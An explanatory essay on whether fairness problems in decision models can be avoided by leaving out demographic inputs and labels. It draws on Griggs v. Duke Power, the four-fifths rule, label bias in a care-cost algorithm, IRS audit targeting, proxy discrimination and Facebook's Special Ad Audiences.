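# Can fairness problems be designed away by choosing non-demographic categories?

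## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical models affect different groups of people when institutions use those models to make decisions. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort applications, welfare offices to pick files for a closer look, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and police forces to compare faces. Law and ethics restrict the use of certain traits in such decisions, including race, sex, age and disability, which lawyers call protected attributes. One common proposal for making a model fair is to leave these attributes out and define every input and output by the task ("likely to repay", "needs investigation", "same person"). Whether this keeps a model from harming one group more than another is a long-standing question in employment law that computer scientists have taken up more recently.

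### The case for neutral categories

If no category in a model names a demographic group, the model cannot sort anyone by a group label. Two applicants with the same record get the same answer, whatever their race or sex, so everyone is held to the same standard. The standard is also relevant, since a lender has good reason to care about repayment and none to care about ancestry. An applicant turned down for poor credit has at least heard a reason that bears on the loan.

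This reasoning has a respectable history. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US statute against employment discrimination. Senators Clifford Case and Joseph Clark, who managed the bill in the Senate, wrote in a memorandum that Title VII's purpose was "to promote hiring on the basis of job qualifications" rather than race or color. Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted the memorandum with approval in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

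The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is a recent official defense of the same outlook. The office's lawyers, who advise the executive branch from within the US Justice Department, argue that Title VII, like the Constitution, guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. They add that nearly every job qualification disadvantages some protected group, so employers held liable for outcomes will start tracking the race of the people they select and adjusting their selections. Their example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the city had itself discriminated by race, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. On this view, a model that ignores race is already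 fair, and correcting its results by race would make it unfair.

The proposal comes in two versions. In the neutral-inputs version, the designer deletes race, sex, age and similar traits from the model's input data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, an entry in a catalog of techniques, gives hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis as typical uses. A hospital, for instance, might limit a diagnostic model to symptoms and medical indicators. The institute also warns about proxies, neutral features such as a postal code that can stand in for the deleted trait.

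The neutral-outputs version concerns what the model predicts. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, takes two useful terms from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. The target variable is the outcome a designer wants to predict. Class labels divide its possible values into categories that do not overlap, such as "spam" and "not spam". In the neutral-outputs version, every class label describes the task rather than a demographic group.

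| Decision | Typical inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Income, debts, past payments | Will repay, or will default |
| Welfare claim | Claim history, missing documents | Needs investigation, or does not |
| Extra medical care | Diagnoses, prescriptions, past treatment | High health need, or not |
| Face comparison | Two photographs | Same person, or different people |

The loan model can satisfy both versions at once, but some systems satisfy only one. In face comparison, the output "same person" names no group, but the input is a photograph that shows skin tone and gives strong hints of age and sex, and deleting a column can't remove that information. A shop's model that guesses a customer's sex from a list of purchases has neutral inputs and a demographic output.

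We can't infer much about results from either version. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. This label doesn't refer to ancestry. But if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live farther from work, traffic and bad public transport will make them late more often, and the label will count against them even if they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

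### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Europe, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule produces markedly worse outcomes for a protected group, and the nearest European concept is indirect discrimination. The company with the punctuality label has avoided disparate treatment, at least if it chose the label in good faith, but it may still have caused a disparate impact.

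*Griggs* separated the two. It concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where the Duke Power Company had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. When it gave up that policy, it began to require a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require passing scores on two commercial aptitude tests from new employees in every department except Labor. Neither requirement mentioned race, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding.

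The justices looked at the consequences instead. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. Burger linked the gap to the inferior education that the state had given Black children in segregated schools. The company had never seriously studied whether employees with diplomas or higher test scores did better work. A vice president testified only that the company expected the requirements to improve the overall quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions.

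The Court ruled against the company without dissent. Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even when the employer has good intentions. An employer can keep such a practice only by showing business necessity, meaning that the requirement is related to job performance.

The ruling is more favorable to neutral categories than its reputation suggests. Burger did not condemn unequal outcomes in themselves. He wrote that Congress had made job qualifications "the controlling factor, so that race, religion, nationality, and sex become irrelevant", which any defender of the proposal could accept. Duke Power lost because it had not shown that its requirements were qualifications for the work. Senator Case had foreseen this problem in 1964, when he opposed an amendment to protect any professionally designed test. He said it would let employers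 use a test "whether it was a good test or not".

Both camps still agree that relevance matters. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device, including résumé-scoring software, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. OPM, the US government's personnel agency, struck the existing disparate-impact guidelines from its hiring rules after the Justice Department opinion, but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. The camps disagree over proof. In *Griggs* the Court put the burden on the employer, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related and leave only irrational or arbitrary practices open to challenge. Congress wrote disparate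 impact into Title VII in 1991, and the opinion does not amend the statute, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Deciding whether a group does "markedly worse" requires a measure. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the good outcome, such as a job or a loan. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for interpreting this ratio, and the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) breaks it into four steps. The employer calculates each group's selection rate, finds the highest, divides every other group's rate by it, and checks whether any result is below four-fifths, or 0.80.

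Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that the employer's model selects 60 from A and 42 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, and

impact ratio = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

Since 0.70 is below 0.80, the rule indicates a disparate impact on group B. The employer would have needed to select at least 48 people from B to reach the threshold.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, carried this arithmetic over to computer models. They write X for the protected attribute, Y for all the other attributes and C for the decision, and find disparate impact when

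Pr(C = yes | X = 0) / Pr(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8,

where X = 0 marks the minority group and X = 1 the majority. The model may see only Y. But nobody can calculate the ratio without X, so an organization that has deleted the protected attribute from its model still needs it from somewhere to find out how the model affects each group.

The four-fifths rule is a rough screen. The EEOC said in 1979 that it was not a legal definition and did not settle whether an employer had broken the law, and gave examples of how it can mislead. Suppose a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.80 threshold. Yet the ban disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often, and the agencies said they would treat it as having an adverse impact.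 Small numbers can cause the opposite mistake. An employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has an impact ratio of 0.67, but four hires are too few to support any conclusion. The regulation in force (EEOC, 2024) contains exceptions for both situations. A ratio under 0.80 is a reason to ask whether the selection method measures what the job needs, but it does not establish liability, and a higher ratio does not rule it out.

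### Counting the errors

The impact ratio compares how often different groups receive an outcome, but it doesn't measure whether the model's predictions were correct. Checking that requires a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's predictions with the truth. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to mark claims as "needs investigation" and later checks all 100 claims from group A, whether or not the model marked them.

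| Group A | Claim has a serious error | Claim is in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is how common the predicted trait is within the group. Here 20 of 100 claims have a serious error, so the base rate is 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait who are wrongly flagged. The model flags 8 of the 80 claims that are in order, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the trait, which is 8 of 24, or 33%. Both error rates count the same eight people but use different denominators. A claimant whose claim is in order will care about the false positive rate, since it gives the chance of an undeserved investigation, while an investigator who opens a flagged file will care more about the false discovery rate.

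Now take 100 claims from group B, of which only 10 have a serious error. The model catches 8 of these and misses 2, the same one-in-five miss rate as in group A. It also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 claims that are in order, so the false positive rate is again 10%. But 9 of the 17 people it flags in group B have done nothing wrong, so the false discovery rate is 53%. This would still pass the four-fifths rule. If the good outcome is to escape investigation, the selection rates are 76% for A and 83% for B, and the impact ratio is 0.92.

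### Four questions in one

The welfare model uses no protected attribute, passes the four-fifths rule and has equal false positive rates, and its flags are still much less reliable for one group than for the other. Duke Power's requirements were neutral on paper and kept out far more Black workers than white ones. Both examples are awkward for the proposal because it runs together four questions that can have different answers:

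1. Does the model use group membership? This is the question of disparate treatment, and the only one that leaving out protected attributes addresses directly. Proxies complicate even this answer.
2. Do outcomes differ by group? Selection rates and impact ratios give the answer, and they require data on who belongs to which group.
3. Does the model measure the same thing in each group? In North Carolina in 1965, the lack of a diploma was weaker evidence about the ability of a Black worker, whom the state had sent to worse schools, than about that of a white one. Selection rates alone cannot reveal such a difference.
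4. Does the model err equally often in each group? To answer this one needs a confusion matrix for every group, a trustworthy record of the truth, and a decision about which error rate matters.

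## Choosing what the model predicts

Before designers choose inputs, they have to decide what the model should predict. Databases have no column for "need", "merit" or "risk", so designers must pick a recorded measure instead. Their choice can put one group at a disadvantage, as the punctuality label did.

### From a task to a recorded label

Suppose a hospital wants to "find patients who need care". Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), described how American health systems turn this task into a prediction problem:

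1. The hospital has a program of extra care with few places, and wants to give them to the patients who will benefit most.
2. Benefit is hard to predict, so the designers assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Future need becomes the target.
3. Need has no single measure, but insurers record what each patient's care costs. Next year's cost becomes the label, the recorded quantity that replaces the target in training.
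4. The model learns to predict the label from the past year's records, and the hospital offers places to the patients with the highest scores.

Some gap between target and label is unavoidable, and it doesn't always affect fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to computer models, uses height as an example. Readings from a ruler vary a little, but the errors usually average out. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so a man and a woman of equal height will tend to have different recorded heights.

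The dating-site figures are an example of label bias. Let T be the target, L the label and G the group. Label bias exists when, for some value t of the target,

E[L | T = t, G = a] ≠ E[L | T = t, G = b],

where E is the expected (average) value. People in the two groups who are equal in what the designers care about get different labels on average. Educational testers make the same comparison for exam questions, under the name differential item functioning.

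Suppose that care costs $1,000 a year per chronic condition in group A, but only $700 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. The hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $5,000, and its model predicts costs perfectly. A patient from group A gets in with five conditions, but a patient from group B needs eight, because seven would cost only $4,900. Checking the predictions against actual costs would find no errors.

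### The care-cost algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial algorithm used across the United States. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra-care program, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. The inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The label was total medical spending in the following year.

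The researchers then compared the scores with patients' actual health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. But their costs were close to those of white patients: $5,147 against $4,995 at the median score. The score was calibrated for cost, meaning that people with the same score had about the same average cost whatever their race, but it was not calibrated for health.

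The difference arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap in costs. The researchers point to other barriers found in earlier studies, such as transportation, work and child care, and to distrust of doctors and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

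They estimated the size of the problem in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase doesn't measure the effect of a new label, because the simulation used patients' race and actual health, and a race-blind model has neither when it makes a prediction.

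To test the label itself, they trained three new models in the same way, without race, and changed only what each one predicted.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

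Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the right label depends on whether the program is meant to save money or treat illness. The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost, because saving money was part of the program's purpose.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The rest of the model stayed the same, and it still excluded race.

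The case is therefore evidence both for and against the neutral-categories proposal, because a neutral label caused the disparity and a better neutral label removed most of it. Both findings depended on the hospital's records of patients' race.

This result is from 2019 and used older data, and the collaboration with the manufacturer was then just beginning. Researchers have continued to use the case. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested a metric that estimates how much data a model needs to learn each group's records. A large gap between groups suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in each. With 1,024 patients, they found a clear gap between Black and white high-risk patients when the label was total cost, and no statistically significant gap when it was chronic conditions.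 The metric could help a hospital compare labels before building a full model, although needing similar amounts of data for each group is only indirect evidence that the groups have equal need.

Sometimes cost is the only label a hospital has. The choice of inputs still matters, because information that helps predict a biased label can make predictions of the target worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compared two models that predicted cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, all about current health, with past costs and demographic traits left out. At every program size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

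### Choosing a different target

In the care-cost case, the label was a poor measure of the target. But the target itself can also disadvantage a group, even if the records are accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects people for audit. The IRS does not collect taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

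Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS has said that its main program for auditing them targets overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other audit policies. Their model selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants when it was used to find overclaimed credits, but at lower rates when it was used to find the largest total amount of underreported tax.

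Predicting total underreporting selects different people than predicting overclaimed credits. The claimants who underreport the most tend to hide business income and are disproportionately not Black. Only part of what they owe shows up as an overclaimed credit. Returns filed by Black claimants more often appear to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those mistakes mainly affect credits. Both targets are neutral and concern real violations of tax law. Auditing for total underreporting would recover more money but cost more per audit, so the IRS has to weigh its budget against both revenue and racial disparity.

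*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on earlier legal work to distinguish three problems. An employer may have a defensible reason for choosing a target that is more common in one group than another, but the disparity is avoidable if another target would serve the business just as well with a smaller disparity. Labels can also be inaccurate. Finally, the available data may predict a target less well for some groups, and those groups will suffer more errors.

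### Labels that record past decisions

Many labels record what an official or manager decided about someone. Criminal risk tools are meant to predict offending, but their designers usually train them on arrests or convictions. In COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, reoffending means a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests as reoffending and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

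The size and direction of the bias depend on the offense. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites evidence that Black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. It also cites a study that found white offenders somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and some kinds of assault. A label that covers "any new arrest" combines these offenses, so a designer might reduce the bias by leaving out drug arrests.

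Policing can also change the meaning of an input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person has probably committed fewer offenses than the other, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. They are more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input to a model that is linear in that input makes predictions of the target (here, reoffending) worse if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the added input correlates with the label (here, rearrest) and the target in opposite directions. Researchers can measure the correlation with the label, but they usually have to make an assumption about the correlation with the target, because nobody observes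 actual offending.

Employment labels have similar weaknesses. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring models often predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which racial and gender bias can affect. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary to measure "employee quality". If a company has paid women less than equally good men, a model that learns from those salaries will rank women lower, even though "high-quality employee" sounds purely merit-based. The "investigation-worthy" label that Amsterdam tried for welfare claims raises the same kind of concern.

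Replacing such ratings with an unbiased label would help but might not be enough. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) examines how a model's score for a written application changes when someone rewrites the name and pronouns to suggest the other gender. It splits the change into two parts. One comes from bias in the label and grows with how strongly the application signals gender. The other is present even if the label is correct.

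Biased labels also make problems hard to detect. Designers normally test a model on records set aside from the training data, and those records contain the same errors. Passi and Barocas warn that if the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, designers can't use them to tell when the model makes a mistake. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, calls this a "biased ruler". In that study, checking a model against labels that were less reliable for some ages misstated the gap in its performance between age groups. Training a model on those labels widened the gap, even when the age groups were balanced.

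### How designers arrive at a label

Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and watched staff choose the label for one project. A company they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, although the company had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a borrower's chances, so the staff defined a good lead as one with a credit score above 500. The team halted the project when its models did little better than chance.

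The team moved from quality to financing, then to dealers' decisions and finally to credit scores because of the data they could get, not on principle. Each step changed who stood to gain. A model that matched people to dealers would have given most borrowers some chance of a loan, whereas the 500-point version might have hidden everyone who scored below 500 from every dealer. Passi and Barocas did not measure the effect on racial or other groups, so the case shows how a label can move away from its original purpose but does not show that this one was discriminatory.

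Analysts now often ask a language model to write the predictive model, and they may let it choose the target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems in child welfare, health care and employment. In each problem, earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. A child-welfare office, for instance, wants to know the risk to a child if it does nothing, but its records include children it investigated and helped, who may have done better as a result. A predictive model trained on all these outcomes may rate children as low-risk because help works for them. If the records contain enough information about how the office decided when to intervene, one remedy is to train only on cases in which it did not.

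None of the six models tested in August 2026 wrote code that dealt with this problem in child welfare or health care without a hint in the prompt. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. In another 57% of child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem but did not adequately fix it. The newer models nearly always handled it correctly once the prompt explained the intervention and the purpose of the predictions. This suggests that they can do the statistics but don't reliably account for the prediction's purpose on their own. Analysts may not catch the mistake either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor.

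Jacobs and Wallach recommend several checks beyond predictive accuracy. Designers can compare a score with relevant facts they left out of the label, as Obermeyer's team did with blood pressure and chronic conditions. They can also look for implausible correlations. Black Americans have worse health on average, so a measure of need that selects few Black patients is suspect. Comparing two scores is less useful if both have the same flaw, since two arrest-based tools will tend to give similar scores. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) also warns against judging a model by a single stand-in for its target. The result can depend heavily on which stand-in the evaluator picks, and the model may also be good at predicting something it should not, such as race or gender.

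### Label bias compared with other data problems

A common explanation for unfair models is that their training data contain too few people from some groups. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared this problem with label bias on seven datasets. They withheld the protected attribute from the inputs, so the models were neutral in the proposal's sense. In some runs they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed some or all of its members' good labels, such as "good credit risk", to bad. They did not alter the test data.

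The table shows the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model correctly identifies a good case in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Proxy strength measures how well the remaining inputs predict the protected attribute, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Prediction and protected attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of good labels flipped | All good labels flipped | Proxy strength |
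|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| High income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Low-crime community, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| High income, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Skin condition, skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Good credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| No reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
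| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing a whole group from the training data usually changed the gap little and sometimes reduced it, whereas flipping labels often increased it sharply. In six of the eight comparisons, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than flipping 20% of the labels, although most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Collecting more data about a disadvantaged group may therefore help little if the labels are biased against it. Ceccon and colleagues advise designers to find and compare several possible labels, and to use scarce, carefully labeled data for testing rather than training.

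The damage was greatest where the other inputs revealed group membership, because the model could learn to apply the bad labels to one group. Where they revealed less, the wrong labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate, so the gap grew less even though the model got worse for everyone. These experiments measure only the bias that the researchers added. For example, the reoffending data used rearrest as the label, so any bias in those arrests remained in both the training and test data.

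## How a model with no demographic inputs recovers group membership

Ceccon and colleagues withheld the protected attribute from their models, but the other inputs often still revealed it. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) says it defeats attempts to achieve fairness by ignoring race or sex, and notes that it can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognized it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismisses this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, as ineffective for the same reason.

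Training makes a model predict its label as accurately as possible, regardless of why a feature helps. If one group has the outcome more often than another, knowing a person's group can improve the prediction, and so can any feature that correlates with the group. When the group itself is missing, the model puts more weight on the correlated features. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. Genes contain information about ancestry, and in the United States ancestry correlates with income, so the model would end up using ancestry without being told to, even if the start-up deleted a few genetic markers.

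### One strong proxy

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. Ten percent of the group A applicants and 20% of the group B applicants will default, and neither rate varies by neighborhood. The bank removes group membership from its data but keeps each applicant's neighborhood. One neighborhood, Eastside, is home to 80% of group B's applicants and 20% of group A's.

| | Eastside | Elsewhere |
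|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 20 | 80 |
| Applicants from group B | 80 | 20 |
| Expected defaults | 2 + 16 = 18 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

A model trained on such records will learn that 18% of Eastside applicants default, compared with 12% of the others. If the bank lends only to people with a predicted risk below 15%, it refuses everyone in Eastside. It then approves 20% of group B and 80% of group A, and

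impact ratio = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25,

which is far below the four-fifths threshold. Living in Eastside makes nobody in this example more likely to default. The neighborhood predicts default only because it predicts group membership.

Withholding group membership did change who gets a loan. A model given that information would have refused everyone in group B and approved everyone in group A. Because neighborhood is an imperfect substitute for group membership, 20 people from group B get loans and 20 low-risk people from group A do not.

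Redlining is the old practice of refusing services to whole neighborhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of color. *Fairness Through Awareness* points out that the disadvantaged group need not be a majority in the refused area. If group B made up only 10% of the bank's applicants, it would make up about 31% of those from Eastside (8 of every 26). A rule against Eastside would still produce approval rates of 20% for group B and 80% for everyone else.

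A correlated feature does not always have this effect. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank with applicants from four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. The bank could infer race from its data, but if it approves applicants from one zip code of each kind and refuses the rest, its decisions don't use that inference. Researchers disagree about when a feature counts as a proxy, but a model's ability to recover a group doesn't prove that it is doing so.

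### Many weak proxies

The bank could fix its problem by dropping the neighborhood, but there is no single feature to drop when the group information is spread thinly over many. Suppose each feature is a yes-or-no fact that is true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and the features are independent within each group. You can then guess someone's group by counting their answers and choosing B if most are "yes" and A if most are "no".

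With one feature, the guess is right 60% of the time. With three, it is right when at least two of them point the right way, which has a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

For any odd number n of features, the probability is the sum of C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n.

| Number of features | Group guessed correctly |
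|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 25 | about 85% |
| 101 | about 98% |

Someone who reviewed these features one at a time would see the same mild 60/40 split 101 times and might reasonably approve each of them. A linear model that gives each feature a small weight and adds up the results does much the same arithmetic as an explicit vote, so its score can follow group membership closely without any step that computes the group.

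Real features overlap, which makes them less informative than this calculation assumes. In the extreme case of 101 copies of a single feature, the guess would still be right only 60% of the time. But commercial models can have hundreds or thousands of inputs. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the authors wrote. One visit reveals little, but a browsing history contains many similar clues. *Classification* argues that when a model has many features, removing the protected attribute will usually leave its predictions essentially unchanged, because other features can substitute for it. It makes an exception for small sets of features chosen by hand to be roughly independent of one another, which may contain no good substitute.

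Two features can also reveal a group together when neither does alone. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found an example in a widely used set of German credit records. The data contain no single women who wanted a car loan, so "single" and "car loan" together imply a man. Single women do buy cars, but a model trained on this dataset can still use the pattern. A man named Yahya, for example, gets a good credit rating for a set of reasons that includes these two facts. The reasons don't include gender, yet no woman in the data could have qualified on the same grounds. Sonna and Grastien also prove that wherever such a pattern exists, one can build two models that agree on every real applicant even though only one uses gender. Inspecting a model's list of inputs is therefore not enough to tell whether it treats men and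 women differently.

### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

To measure how removing demographic inputs changes a large commercial system, researchers need versions with and without them. A legal settlement created such a pair at Facebook. The company's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, called the source audience, and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act. They settled a year later, and Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, employment and credit ads.

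The modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, could not use a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or "interested in" field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook told advertisers that the tool looked for similarities in online behavior and activity.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two tools. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina, which list each voter's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race, to build lists of 10,000 people with a known skew, such as women only. They uploaded each list to both tools and asked each for its smallest audience, 1% of the US population. To measure gender and age, they showed both audiences the same plain ad for Google's search engine and took the results from Facebook's own reports.

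When the source list contained only women, the Lookalike ad's audience was 96.1% women and the Special Ad version's was 91.2% women. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% men for Lookalike and over 95% men for Special Ad. Both tools' audiences also skewed somewhat toward men for other reasons, possibly competition from other advertisers or Facebook's system for delivering ads. For instance, a source list that was half men produced a Lookalike audience that was about 70% men. The small difference between the tools is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

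The results for age were similar. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9, and lists of people aged 65 and over produced audiences with average ages between 57 and 63, whether or not the tool could consider age. Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed for the older groups.

Facebook does not report the race or politics of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated these indirectly. They uploaded a separate list of 900,000 white voters and checked how far Facebook's estimate of an audience's size fell when they excluded everyone on the list. In their example, Facebook could reach about 81,000 people on the list, and excluding them cut the estimated audience from 397,000 to 360,000. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000, or 46%. They did the same with lists of Black voters, Democrats and Republicans.

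| Source list | Share of these voters found in the audience | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black / white | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Black / white | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
| Democrats | Democrats / Republicans | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Democrats / Republicans | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

The racial gap in these audiences was no smaller after the change. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new source lists for each race, the gap persisted but was slightly smaller with Special Ad Audiences. They describe the evidence on race as suggestive because most people in the audiences did not appear in the voter records. The fields named in the settlement included zip code and school, which can reveal race, but not race itself.

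The researchers then imitated an employer who wants to recruit people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They made a comparison list of 11,000 users from random American phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people a generic job ad reached in the Special Ad audience built from Facebook employees, compared with 54% in the one built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. An employer with a mostly male staff could have used the tool in good faith, assuming it ignored gender, and still advertised mostly to men.

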